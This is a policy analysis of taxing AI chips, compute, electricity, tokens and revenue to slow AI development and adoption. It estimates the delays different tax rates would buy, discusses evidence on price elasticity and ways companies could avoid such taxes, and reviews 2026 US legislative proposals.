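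The independent body would find it hard to separate the effect of AI on real wages from the effects of recessions and rising energy prices. The tax would also come late, because many employers would already have installed the systems and dismissed staff by the time average wages fell. It could slow the next round of automation but would do little for people who had just lost their jobs. The proposal is still better than a fixed rate for a government that is unsure how AI will affect employment. The body could reduce the delay by watching vacancies and entry-level hiring as well as wages.

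The rule gives no protection against harms that do not affect wages. AI could raise wages for years while companies developed a system that nobody could control, and during those years the government would be paying people to use more AI.

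## How much time a tax buys

Suppose that the use of a technology doubles every year and a government imposes a tax that cuts that use in half. A year later, use is back to its level before the tax. If the government keeps the tax, use will stay one year behind where it would otherwise have been, but the delay will not grow.

The computing behind the most capable AI models doubles about every five months, so a tax that doubled the price of that computing might delay such models by less than half a year.

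### The delay from a constant tax

Let G be the factor by which use grows each year without the tax, e the elasticity, and t the percentage tax, written so that t = 1 means 100 per cent. If sellers pass on the whole tax, the price rises by a factor of 1 + t, and use falls by a factor of (1 + t)^e. The delay is the number of years, D, that use takes to grow by that factor again. Use grows by a factor of G^D in D years, so G^D = (1 + t)^e. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

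D = e × ln(1 + t) / ln(G)

The formula assumes that sellers pass on the whole tax, that buyers respond at once and that their elasticity is the same at every price. Above all, it assumes that the tax leaves G unchanged, so use grows as fast after the tax as before.

The computing used to train frontier language models, the most capable of their time, grows fivefold every year, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of charts from the research group Epoch AI. With G = 5 and e = 1, a 100 per cent tax delays this growth by ln(2)/ln(5) = 0.43 years, or about five months. A one-year delay requires a 400 per cent tax. If e is 0.5, it requires a 2,400 per cent tax, and a company would pay $25 million for computing that used to cost $1 million. Uncertainty about the growth rate matters less than uncertainty about the elasticity. Epoch AI gives a range of fourfold to sixfold growth, and across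 that range the delay from a 100 per cent tax is between four and a half and six months.

Developers also find better methods that let them train an equally good model with less computing. If methods became three times as efficient each year, the effective amount of computing would grow by a factor of 5 × 3 = 15 a year. A company with half as much hardware could then make up the difference in about three months.

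The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter may be a better measure of AI's spread through the economy. It grows 2.5-fold a year in the same charts.

| What grows | Growth per year | Delay from a 100% tax, e = 1 | Delay from a 100% tax, e = 0.5 | Tax for a one-year delay, e = 1 | Tax for a one-year delay, e = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power of new AI chips | 2.5× | 9 months | 4.5 months | 150% | 525% |
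| Computing used to train frontier models | 5× | 5 months | 2.6 months | 400% | 2,400% |
| The same, with methods improving threefold | 15× | 3 months | 1.5 months | 1,400% | 22,400% |

A small tax barely delays something that grows this fast, but it delays a technology that spreads slowly for much longer. The highest rate that Costinot and Werning calculated for robots, 3.7 per cent, would delay frontier training by about eight days if e = 1. If a technology's use grew by 10 per cent a year, the same rate would delay it by four and a half months, and a 100 per cent tax would delay it by seven years.

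AI's growth may slow too. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of new chips grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. The leading developers' computing power has grown faster than the total because they have taken a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI points out that once their share is much larger, their growth will depend more directly on how many chips the world makes. If the growth of training compute fell from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year for that reason, a 100 per cent tax would buy nine months instead of five.

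### A tax that rises every year

A constant tax lowers use at every date but doesn't change its growth rate. To lower the growth rate, a government has to keep raising the tax. If 1 + t grows by a factor of h each year, use grows by a factor of G/h^e.

Suppose a government wants to cut the growth of training compute from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, and e = 1. The taxed price then has to double every year relative to the untaxed price. The tax would be 100 per cent after one year, 300 per cent after two, 700 per cent after three and 3,100 per cent after five. By then, training compute would be about two years and two months behind where it would have been without the tax. With e = 0.5, the taxed price would have to quadruple every year relative to the untaxed price, and the tax would be 6,300 per cent after three years.

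If the government stops raising the tax, growth returns to fivefold a year. The delay so far remains, but it doesn't get longer. So a legislature that wanted a steady slowdown would have to approve a large increase every year, or write the whole schedule into law at the start and resist repealing it.

Announcing the schedule creates another problem if the tax is on chip sales. A company that expects the tax to double next year has a reason to buy next year's chips now, which would speed up AI for a while. A tax on tokens avoids this problem because customers cannot stockpile answers to questions that nobody has asked yet.

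### How strongly buyers respond to the price

The delay is proportional to the elasticity, which economists have only begun to measure for AI. Most of their data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, compared the daily sales of providers selling the same open-weight model at different prices. When a provider's price was 1 per cent higher, it sold about 1.1 per cent fewer tokens. But many of the lost customers would have bought the same model from another provider. Customers could not avoid a tax on every provider by switching, and Demirer and colleagues say that demand across the whole market responds substantially less to price. OpenRouter's software also chooses the provider for some customers, partly by price, so part of the measured response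 comes from the software.

Lisk (2026) estimated demand for broad groups of models on OpenRouter and got an average elasticity of about 0.78 or 1.10, depending on how large the potential market was assumed to be compared with sales on the platform. This assumption is hard to check because nobody can observe the customers who might have bought and didn't.

A price cut in the summer of 2026 suggests that demand responds more strongly to price. From 27 July to 14 August, OpenRouter sold two of OpenAI's smaller models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, at half price, and three days into the sale OpenAI also cut its own prices for them. Together, the cuts made Terra 60 per cent cheaper and Luna 90 per cent cheaper. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use of Terra rose 5.6-fold and use of Luna 13.8-fold, which would imply elasticities of roughly 1.9 and 1.1. However,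 about three quarters of the two models' gain in market share came from other companies, and some customers may have moved to OpenRouter from elsewhere to get the discount.

The end of the half-price sale is more relevant to a tax, because it doubled the two models' prices. Yet over the next six days, average daily use of the models was 38 per cent higher than during the sale. Six days are too few to draw much from, and the models were still new and gaining customers. But the increase is a reason not to assume that people who adopt AI when it gets cheaper will give it up when it gets more expensive.

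Users' responses to price also vary widely around the average. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens sold through OpenRouter, describes demand as inelastic overall. Businesses pay high prices for critical tasks, while hobbyists move to cheaper models. A tax would therefore slow hobbyists more than the businesses that are replacing workers.

For the whole market in the short run, an elasticity of 1 is probably too high and 0.5 may be closer, though it could be higher over several years. Demirer and colleagues note that firms take time to decide whether and how to use AI, so daily price changes are poor evidence about those decisions. All these estimates are for tokens, and there seems to be no comparable measurement for the computing that developers use in training, which matters most to people who want to slow development.

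### When the tax changes the growth rate

If e = 1 and a company passes on a 100 per cent token tax, its sales halve, and so does the income that helps pay for its next model. Epoch AI attributes the fast growth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing to their rapidly growing revenue and funding. A tax that reduced both could therefore lower G as well as cause the one-off delay.

Even a modest slowdown in growth would soon matter. If a 100 per cent tax reduced the growth of training compute from fivefold to fourfold a year, the delay would start at about five months and increase by about 1.7 months every year, exceeding thirteen months after five years. It is uncertain whether a tax would have this effect, because investors also pay for much of the computing and might keep paying if they expected large profits later.

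A tax on computing could also speed up growth, because it makes each saved hour of computing worth more, and developers would put more effort into methods that need less computing. Gordon and Patel consider this a weakness of the tax even as a source of revenue, because the tax base shrinks as training becomes more efficient.

Companies in a race might respond very little to the price of computing. A developer may think computing is worth almost any price if it expects the first company with a much better system to win most of the market. If e were 0.2, a 100 per cent tax would delay training by one month. But a company that already spends every dollar it can raise will get half as much computing if the price doubles, as if e were 1. So a race weakens the tax only to the extent that companies can find more money. A large firm with profits from advertising or cloud services could do that more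 easily than a start-up, so the tax might leave the race to the richest competitors.

Scarcity can weaken the tax even if buyers are sensitive to price, because sellers of scarce chips may absorb it, as the owners of finished data centres do. Suppose a manufacturer can make a million chips this year at a cost of $8,000 each and sell them all for $30,000 each. If the government taxes each chip $10,000, the manufacturer does best by accepting $20,000 per chip after tax, so buyers still pay $30,000 and buy all the chips, and the tax does not delay AI.

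Computing was scarce in 2026. Tunguz's *There's not enough AI* cites a Fortune report that Amazon would spend $220 billion that year and still not have enough capacity to meet demand. While such shortages last, a tax on chips or data centres could raise money without slowing AI much, because sellers might absorb part of it. If they absorbed half of a 100 per cent tax, the price would rise by 50 per cent, and with G = 5 and e = 1 the delay would be three months instead of five. The tax would have more effect later if lower profits led manufacturers to build fewer factories.

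### Fifty cents per million tokens

The formula is for a percentage tax. A per-unit tax can be a large share of one model's price and a tiny share of another's. According to Digital Today, the investor Mark Cuban proposed a tax of less than 50 cents per million tokens. In November 2026, Willison (2026) listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million tokens of input, the text a customer sends, and $40 per million tokens of output. Three small models, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Meta's Muse Ember, cost 10 cents per million tokens of input and 50 cents per million tokens of output, apart from a surcharge for very long inputs.

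Suppose a company runs a job with 3 million input tokens and 1 million output tokens, and the full 50-cent tax applies to both.

| Model | Price without the tax | Tax | Increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 | $64.00 | $2.00 | 3% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 or Muse Ember | $0.80 | $2.00 | 250% |

With e = 1 and fivefold growth, the tax would delay use of the expensive models by a week and use of the cheap ones by nine months. It would also make the expensive models relatively more attractive, because they would cost about 24 times as much as the cheap ones instead of 80 times. People who worry about the most capable systems would want the opposite. A percentage tax would leave the price ratio at 80.

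Willison also points out that prices per token are a poor guide to the cost of a task, since some models use far more tokens than others to reason about the same problem. A per-unit tax therefore falls more heavily on those models. It also rewards companies for redefining the unit. *Position* (2026), which argues for a token tax, expects it to encourage providers to divide text into tokens more efficiently. A provider that fitted twice as much text into each token would halve its per-unit tax while doing the same work for its customers. The paper's example uses a percentage tax, under which the provider would gain nothing from this change if it charged the same for the text.

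When a price falls, a fixed per-unit tax adds a larger percentage to it. On 30 July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 per cent (Willison, 2026, *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*). A per-unit tax that added 20 per cent to the price on 29 July would have added 100 per cent the next day. If a $10 service halves in price every year, a $2 tax adds 20 per cent at first and 640 per cent after five years. With e = 1 and fivefold growth, the delay from the $2 tax increases from six weeks to fifteen months over that period, while the delay from a 20 per cent tax stays at six weeks.

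A per-unit tax is therefore one way to get a rising tax without a vote every year. The price including the tax cannot fall below $2, so falling prices eventually stop adding to the growth in use. In this example, use grows fivefold a year, with falling prices contributing a factor of two, so growth eventually slows to 2.5-fold a year.

A per-unit token tax would slow the spread of cheap AI through the economy, but would do much less to slow advances at the frontier. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a model as good as GPT-4, the best available in 2023, had fallen by a factor of 1,000 in two years. Yet the average price customers paid hardly changed over 2025, because they kept moving to better models. As a percentage of the price, the tax therefore rises steadily for someone who is content with last year's model, but stays roughly constant for someone who always buys the latest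 one.

Inflation has the opposite effect, as the American tax on machine guns shows. In 1934 Congress set a $200 tax on making or transferring a machine gun. A Thompson submachine gun cost about that much, so the tax roughly doubled what a buyer had to pay. Congress never linked the tax to inflation, and the rate for machine guns is still $200, although consumer prices have risen more than twentyfold. A gun whose price had kept up with inflation would now cost over $4,000, and the tax would add less than 5 per cent. Machine guns remain rare in private hands mainly because Congress in 1986 banned civilians from acquiring newly made ones.

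At 3 per cent inflation, a token tax of 50 cents would lose about a quarter of its value in ten years. Congress could prevent this by raising the tax with inflation. For AI, this adjustment would matter much less than falling token prices, but a tax on a technology whose price keeps up with inflation would gradually weaken without it.

### Time near dangerous capabilities

A year of delay is more useful at some stages than at others. Felipe Calero argues in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that preparation achieves most in a "critical window", when AI is close to a dangerous capability but does not have it yet. Safety researchers can then experiment on systems that resemble the ones they fear, with more help from AI. For unemployment, the window might open when job losses begin, because voters and politicians would then be most willing to act.

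A constant tax does not lengthen this window. Suppose the window begins when a company can afford 100 units of computing for a training run and ends when it can afford 500. If that amount grows fivefold a year, developers pass through the window in one year. A constant tax of 400 per cent, with e = 1, delays their arrival by a year, but they still pass through in one year. If a rising tax reduced growth to 2.5-fold a year, they would take 21 months.

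Repealing the tax too early could leave safety researchers with less time in the window than if the government had never imposed it. If the government abolished the 400 per cent tax just as developers reached 100 units, they could immediately afford 500, and they would go through the window as fast as they could get the chips.

An overhang, the progress in hardware and methods that builds up while a restriction holds, makes this sudden catching up possible. During a six-month pause in large training runs, engineers still design better chips and researchers still improve their methods. When the pause ends, developers can use all of this progress at once. Calero argues that such a pause would do little good, and might do harm, if it ended before the critical window. The harm would be greater if the pause had been long or severe, or if the window came soon after it.

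Under a constant percentage tax, developers keep buying more computing as chips improve, so the overhang, the gap between what they use and what they would use without the tax, stays at a factor of (1 + t)^e. Companies also become willing to pay more as AI becomes more valuable. Calero calls this a release valve, but it also means the tax slows them less. A rising tax slows developers for longer but makes the overhang grow.

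A large overhang makes any restriction harder to enforce. As chips and methods improve, more companies and countries can afford to build the banned or heavily taxed system, and each would gain more by breaking the rules. But a restriction that lasts for years can slow the growth of the overhang. Chip makers improve their products partly by making them in large numbers, so weaker demand would slow hardware progress too. A shortage of chips would also limit how quickly developers could catch up after a repeal.

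Nobody knows exactly where the window is, so Calero recommends restrictions that a government can tighten or loosen as evidence comes in. He also warns that lingering in the window has risks, such as the theft of a nearly dangerous model. He would consider a complete pause if the danger were likely to appear suddenly, without useful warning signs, or if preparation needed more time than a slowdown could provide.

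His argument is persuasive for safety research that depends on having advanced systems to study. It is weaker for preparations that take years however capable AI is, such as passing laws, training inspectors or negotiating a treaty. A constant tax that delayed the whole window by a year would give people an extra year for that work. But if a government wants to slow AI inside the window, it should have a system for collecting the tax ready beforehand and save the steepest increases for the window itself.

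### Why a tax that slows much raises little

Above a certain rate, raising the tax further slows AI more but brings in less revenue. Suppose a company's AI service performs 1,000 tasks a day, and each extra dollar of tax per task leads customers to give 50 of those tasks back to people. The last column of the table converts the fall in use into a delay, assuming use grows fivefold a year.

| Tax per task | Tasks still done by AI | Revenue per day | Delay |
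| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2 | 900 | $1,800 | 1 month |
| $5 | 750 | $3,750 | 2 months |
| $10 | 500 | $5,000 | 5 months |
| $15 | 250 | $3,750 | 10 months |
| $19 | 50 | $950 | 22 months |

Raising the tax to as much as $10 increases both revenue and the delay to AI. Raising it further lengthens the delay but reduces revenue. The $15 tax raises the same revenue as the $5 tax and delays AI about five times as long.

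The turning point depends on how easily customers can do without AI. If the elasticity stayed at 1 or below at every price, revenue would keep rising however high the tax went. Measured elasticities are close to 1, but they come from ordinary price changes, and nobody has observed how customers respond to a tax of 400 per cent. At some price, customers will find it cheaper to hire a person, run an open-weight model on their own machines or buy from abroad, and the tax will then lose much of its base.

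Growth in use can hide the conflict. With use growing fivefold a year, even the $19 tax would soon raise more than the $10 tax did in its first year. But until AI caught up with the price of human work, the government would at any given time be collecting less than it could have at $10.

*Position* recommends taxing finished AI services so as not to discourage investment in infrastructure, but someone who wanted to slow development would use the tax to discourage that investment. If the government spent the revenue on retraining or safety research, each month of delay would be more useful, but it might come to depend on the money. In the example, a finance ministry that relied on the $10 tax would have to give up a quarter of the revenue to get the next five months of delay.

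## What to tax: chips, computing, electricity, use or profit

A government could tax the chips used for AI, the computing a developer does to train a model, the electricity a data centre supplies, customers' use of the model, or the developer's profit. A tax on profit slows AI companies very little compared with a tax on chips, which slows almost everything they do.

### Chips

A tax on AI chips slows both development and diffusion, because the same chip can train new models and run old ones. It is also fairly easy to collect, since a handful of companies design nearly all the advanced chips and officials can count them as they enter the country. The buyer, usually the operator of a data centre, pays once and then has no reason to use the chip less. The tax therefore slows the growth of computing but doesn't reduce the use of chips that are already running.

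A tax on AI chips needs a legal definition of an AI chip, and manufacturers can design products to fall outside it. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that combined high computing power with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with connections slow enough to comply. A tax that started at a certain level of performance would encourage similar redesigns. A tax in proportion to computing power, with no threshold, would remove that incentive, but it would also make phones and games consoles more expensive.

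The United States already has a charge on some AI chips, though its purpose is not to slow the technology. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, and the president said the government would take 25 per cent of the sales. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government designed the charge as a tariff on chips that enter the United States on their way from Taiwan to China. On a $30,000 chip, the tariff is $7,500. Chinese buyers would probably pay most of it, since Nvidia could sell a scarce chip elsewhere for the full price.

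The charge came with permission to buy a chip that US law had kept out of China, so a Chinese company that pays $37,500 for an H200 gets more computing than it would have had under the ban. The charge has also had little chance to raise money. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. None had shipped as of May, and Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China.

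### Electricity and data centres

Electricity is one of the easiest tax bases to measure because data centres already have meters. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) describes Senator Elizabeth Warren as a leading proponent of taxing the AI industry. She wants AI companies to pay partly according to the energy their data centres consume. Other states may limit taxes on AI instead. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Taxing Bias* (2025) reports that the American Legislative Exchange Council, whose members include state legislators and companies, adopted a model law that would stop states from passing taxes that unfairly disadvantage AI.

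In August 2026 Representative Andrea Salinas introduced a bill, H.R. 10102, to tax the electricity used by data centres with more than 1 megawatt of capacity at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. She expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. To raise that much, these data centres would have to use 176 billion kilowatt-hours a year.

A tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour would hardly slow AI. A $30,000 chip that draws 1.4 kilowatts around the clock, including its share of the cooling, uses about 12,300 kilowatt-hours a year. The tax on that is $123 a year, or a little over $600 in five years, which is 2 per cent of the chip's price. If demand falls by 1 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in price, the tax would delay the growth in AI chips by about a week.

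The tax would do more to change how companies use electricity. At a price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, it adds an eighth to the bill, which gives companies a reason to buy chips that do more work per kilowatt-hour. Faivre and Cen think a tax might not reduce the number of data centres but could make them more efficient. Their main concern is the people who live near data centres. In Ohio, the utility AEP told households to expect their bills to rise by $27 in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres.

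Bills can also rise because utilities build for demand that never comes. A tax on electricity use does not address that, but a tax on the capacity a data centre reserves would give its owner a reason to forecast its demand accurately. Ohio instead requires large data centres to pay for at least 85 per cent of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less.

An electricity meter can't show what the electricity was used for. Faivre and Cen ask whether electricity that produces search results counts as AI use if the results later help to train a model. If the law taxed only AI, companies would claim that as much of their computing as possible was for something else. A tax on all computing would also fall on computing for bank records and, as Pascual Restrepo objected, for drug discovery. Companies could also avoid the tax by building several sites just under 1 megawatt,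 or by generating their own power if the law didn't cover electricity that never passes through a utility's meter.

In a white paper in August 2026, Senator Ron Wyden proposed a different base, the gross receipts of companies that operate US data centres. He planned to publish draft legislation in the autumn. If a company rents computing to others, its receipts are easy to find in its accounts. But a company that uses its data centres only for its own research has no receipts from them, so the law would have to assign a price to that computing.

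Wyden would also end several tax breaks for data centres, including the right to deduct the whole cost of equipment in the year of purchase. In July, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill to end the same deduction. Suppose a profitable company buys a $30,000 chip. At the 21 per cent corporate tax rate, deducting the full cost immediately saves it $6,300. If it had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, it would save $1,260 a year, which is worth about $5,430 today at an interest rate of 8 per cent. Losing the tax break would therefore cost the company about $870, roughly the same as a 3 per cent tax on the chip. A developer without profits has no tax bill to reduce, so the change would affect it only if the cloud provider it rents computing from raised prices.

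Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute wants to end the industry's subsidies, and Leddy quotes him predicting that companies will build the data centres anyway. If he is right, ending the deduction would save the government money without slowing AI much.

### Training runs and research computing

A government that wants to slow development but not diffusion could tax the computing that developers use to train models. The European Union's AI Act and an executive order by President Biden have already used the number of floating-point operations in training as a rough guide to how capable and risky a model is. A final training run is also hard to hide because it is a single enormous job.

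But Calero cites an estimate that final training runs take only about 10 per cent of the computing used in AI research and development, though he cautions that the estimate comes mainly from one company in one year. The rest goes to experiments, failed runs and other work such as producing artificial training data. If a company spends $100 million on its final run and $900 million on everything else, a 100 per cent tax on final runs raises its total cost by a tenth, and its researchers can keep looking for better methods at full speed.

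Calero therefore proposes a tax on all research computing, at a rate that rises as a company uses more. Small companies would pay nothing. In addition to the tax, Calero would cap each company's total and the amount used in any single training run.

Suppose a unit of computing costs $1 million. The first 100 units are tax-free, the next 100 are taxed at 50 per cent and any further units are taxed at 200 per cent. (Calero does not suggest rates.) A company that uses 250 units owes $50 million on the second hundred and $100 million on the last 50. The company can reduce this bill in several ways.

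| What the company does | Research units reported | Total tax ($ million) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports everything | 250 | 150 |
| Records 50 units as work for customers | 200 | 50 |
| Splits into two companies | 125 each | 25 |
| Splits into three companies | About 83 each | 0 |

The law can deal with splitting by adding together all companies under the same ownership. False labels are harder to deal with, but AI companies track their computing closely, so auditors could start with those records. Calero suggests a rough check that subtracts the computing a company uses to serve customers from all the computing it owns. He admits that a company could still cheat by inflating the customer figure. The cap on single training runs helps a little, because a huge training run is difficult to pass off as computing used to serve customers.

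Even an honest company would find some computing hard to classify. A developer might use its model to write training data for the next one, or to help its finance department. Calero would count any computing that the company controls and whose results help its research. He would measure it in floating-point operations, because companies could more easily manipulate figures for spending or hours of chip use, and he would include failed runs.

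The rate rises with use, so the tax slows the leading companies most and lets others catch up. Calero notes the same effect for caps on individual companies, and says it makes some risks worse. If the danger comes from companies racing one another, five developers close to the frontier may be more dangerous than two. The leaders' discoveries also reach their rivals through published research and staff who change jobs. Still, research computing is the tax base closest to what a government needs to tax if it fears systems nobody has built yet.

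### Training data

A tax on training data also falls on developers. Ramzanali includes platforms and data brokers among those who could pay taxes on data. Faivre and Cen report that OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 240 billion tokens of text and that Meta trained the more recent Llama 3 on 15 trillion. A tax of $1 per million tokens would have cost OpenAI $240,000 for GPT-3 and Meta $15 million for Llama 3. Developers could pay less by training on the same text several times or by having models write new text. They could also underreport how much text they used, since copying a web page doesn't generate an invoice.

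The tax makes more sense as a way to pay writers and artists whose work companies use without permission. Artists and authors have sued over this, and in a case against Anthropic, the court held that using books to train a model was fair use. A tax could raise money for authors before the courts settle the question. But it would be a weak brake unless the rate were high enough to make text a large part of a model's cost.

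### Tokens

A token tax falls on the use of finished models, so it mainly slows their spread. Mark Cuban's proposed tax of less than 50 cents per million tokens would be largest, relative to price, for cheap models. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said it was willing to pay a 10 per cent tax on its token use. If use grew fivefold a year and the price elasticity of demand were 1, a 10 per cent tax would delay the growth in use by about three weeks.

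To tax tokens, a government must know how many tokens a company's models process, but only the developer can see everything a model does to produce an answer. Some models write thousands of tokens of hidden reasoning before the reply the customer sees, and software can divide the same text into tokens in more than one way. A developer that charges by the token also has an incentive to overstate the count to customers and understate it to the tax authority.

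In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez propose that cloud providers do the checking. A cloud provider that runs a developer's models already records how much computing they use and whether it goes to training or to answering customers. Under the proposal it would also have to record tokens, and it would work out the tax in up to three steps:

1. The cloud provider compares the developer's reported count with its own records, without access to the inside of the model. If the figures agree, it reports the tax to the government.
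2. If this check fails, the developer pays according to a norm, the average number of tokens that a model of that type uses to answer a request. There would be separate norms for different languages, because the same sentence takes more tokens in some than in others. Norway uses norms in a similar way to prevent tax evasion.
3. If the norm does not work either, the developer has to show outside auditors how the model produced its text, so that they can confirm the count.

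Suppose the norm for a model is 2,000 tokens per request. A developer that reports 1,200 would pay tax on 2,000. But if the model used 5,000 because it reasoned at length, the developer could report 2,000 and avoid three fifths of the tax without attracting attention. Officials would also have to keep revising the norms as models changed, and make sure a developer was running the model it claimed.

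Irwin, Wu and Barez accept that only the third step would work today, because nobody has solved the technical problems in the first two. The third is also the hardest to put into law, since developers treat the workings of their models as trade secrets. Some companies, such as Google, are both developer and cloud provider. *Position* would apply the same duties to such a company, which would then be checking its own figures.

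However, the tax in *Position* is a percentage of the developer's bill, so a tax authority could rely mostly on ordinary invoices. Counting tokens matters for a per-unit tax like Cuban's and for any use of AI that has no bill.

One such case is a law firm that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers, so no cloud provider can check its token count either. Irwin, Wu and Barez call this a core problem for their scheme. They suggest research into an international register of advanced chips and into hardware that can prove how it is being used. If the firm rented servers instead, the cloud provider could report the hours of computing, and officials could estimate the tokens from those. Either way, the government would be close to taxing computing instead of tokens.

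A developer may also run thousands of copies of its own model to write software and do research. If it rents its computing, the cloud provider can see this work, but the developer pays no price for using its own model, so there is nothing on which to charge a percentage. The tax in *Position* exempts businesses, so it would not apply here and would do little to slow job losses.

### What margarine makers did

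The American margarine tax shows how much effort people will put into qualifying for a lower tax rate. Dairy farmers wanted protection from margarine, and in 1886 Congress taxed it at 2 cents a pound. Margarine is naturally pale, so manufacturers dyed it yellow to look like butter. In 1902 Congress raised the tax on artificially coloured margarine to 10 cents a pound and cut the tax on the uncoloured kind to a quarter of a cent.

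People still wanted yellow margarine, so manufacturers sold it white with a separate capsule of dye. Families mixed in the colour at home, which took a few minutes and saved 9¾ cents a pound in tax. Manufacturers also used oils that were already yellow, until Congress extended the higher rate to naturally yellow margarine in 1931. The federal taxes lasted until 1950.

The 1902 law did try to reach people who added the colour later. It treated a hotel that dyed margarine for its guests as a manufacturer, but exempted families who dyed it for their own table. Unlike hotels, home kitchens were too numerous to inspect.

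The developer of an open-weight model likewise supplies an untaxed product, which users then run on their own computers. Running a large model is much harder than kneading dye into margarine because it takes expensive chips and skilled staff, so a small firm might pay a 10 per cent token tax to avoid the trouble. A bank with its own data centre is more like the hotel, since it would save more by running its own model but would also be easier to inspect.

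This puts a ceiling on any token tax. Suppose a company pays $100 for a job that it could do equally well with an open-weight model on its own machines for $130. A tax of 20 per cent leaves the paid service cheaper, but at 40 per cent the company will switch. AI still does the job, so the higher tax neither slows the use of AI nor raises any revenue. The ceiling falls as open-weight models improve and become easier to run. A tax on chips avoids much of this problem, because the company would pay it whichever model it ran.

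### A rate that rises with capability

Calero also objects that a flat token tax treats a simple program that tidies up an accountant's notes the same as a system that can do the accountant's whole job. He proposes taxing the use of AI at a rate that rises with the system's capability, because he thinks more capable systems may be more likely to replace workers than to help them.

The tax rate might be zero for simple systems, 10 per cent for today's better models and 50 per cent for the most capable. This would reverse the effect of Cuban's tax. Customers would have a reason to choose the least capable model that could do the job, and developers would earn less from each new advance.

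Capability is hard to measure. Calero considers using the computing a model needs per request, but calls it an imperfect guide. A small, well-designed model can outperform a large, clumsy one. If officials used a test instead, a developer would pay less tax on a model that did badly on the test but did customers' work well. The open-weight ceiling would also limit the tax at the top of the scale, where the rates are highest. Calero admits that taxes are poorly suited to preventing job losses if open-weight models are good enough to cause them.

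He is also unsure that job losses depend on how capable AI is. If they turned out to depend instead on how much of it firms use, he would switch to a flat rate, and if AI caused no job losses, he would not tax it. He is more tentative about this tax than about the one on research computing. His caution seems right, because floating-point operations are far easier to define than capability.

### Revenue and the AI Tax and Work Protection Act

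A revenue tax is simpler than a token tax because companies already report their sales. Dario Amodei has suggested that the federal government take 3 per cent of the revenue from the use of AI models and redistribute it. Osmonbekov reports that Amodei called this a "reasonable solution to the problem" although it was against his own economic interest.

Companies can avoid a tax on AI revenue by selling AI together with other products. If a firm sells office software for $20 and an AI assistant for $10, it can sell both for $30 and claim that $28 of that is for the software. It can also give the assistant away and earn money from advertising. A tax on all the firm's revenue would prevent this, but would hardly affect how much AI it used.

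Representative Greg Casar's AI Tax and Work Protection Act, H.R. 10044, combines both bases. He introduced it on 6 August 2026 with Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs. A company would pay 2 per cent of the value of its tokens or 3 per cent of its revenue from AI services and certain deals with related companies, whichever was higher. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, these rates would apply while the U-4 unemployment rate was at or below 5 per cent. U-4 counts people who are looking for work and those who have stopped looking because they think there is none. Some research and nonprofit uses would be exempt.

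Because the revenue rate is higher, a company pays the token-based tax only when its tokens are worth more than one and a half times its revenue. A company with $10 billion in AI sales that processes $10 billion worth of tokens would owe $200 million based on tokens or $300 million based on revenue, and it pays the larger amount. If it also processes $6 billion worth of tokens for free users and its own research, the token-based tax rises to $320 million, and it pays that instead.

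Whether the bill would tax a developer's use of its own models depends on which tokens it counts. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office, refers to the value of the tokens that companies sell, whereas PolicyRisk refers to the market value of the tokens they process. Only a tax on processed tokens would cover a developer that uses its own models for research, and officials would then have to estimate the price of tokens that nobody bought.

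The bill also covers open-weight models. A company that deploys one would pay the tax itself if it used the model to reduce its workforce costs. This resembles the margarine law's treatment of hotels, and it could work for a large employer that announces layoffs and installs AI in the same month. But officials would have to prove both that a company used the model and that it did so to reduce workforce costs, and the company could blame its layoffs on weak sales.

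At its starting rate, the tax would be a very weak brake, delaying use by about a week under the assumptions applied to Weinberg's rate. Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026) quotes Casar as saying that "the tax starts small, but if unemployment goes up, the tax rate goes up". The revenue would pay for jobs in areas such as housing, infrastructure, childcare and care for the elderly.

If the rate is tied to unemployment, officials do not have to decide which jobs AI has destroyed. But the rate would also rise in an ordinary recession, as it would under Choi and Connell's rule. And it might not rise if people who lost good jobs to AI quickly found worse ones. The bill would let the Treasury suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency. It would also give the Bureau of Labor Statistics $20 million a year to study AI's effects on work, including lower pay and shorter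 hours, and those studies could help Congress choose a better trigger.

The bill has not become law. The U.S. Congress's record of the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) shows that it went to the House committees on Education and Workforce and on Ways and Means, and PolicyRisk lists no votes on it. Representative Ro Khanna joined as a sponsor on 20 August. Bills lapse at the end of each Congress, so unless this one passes before 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

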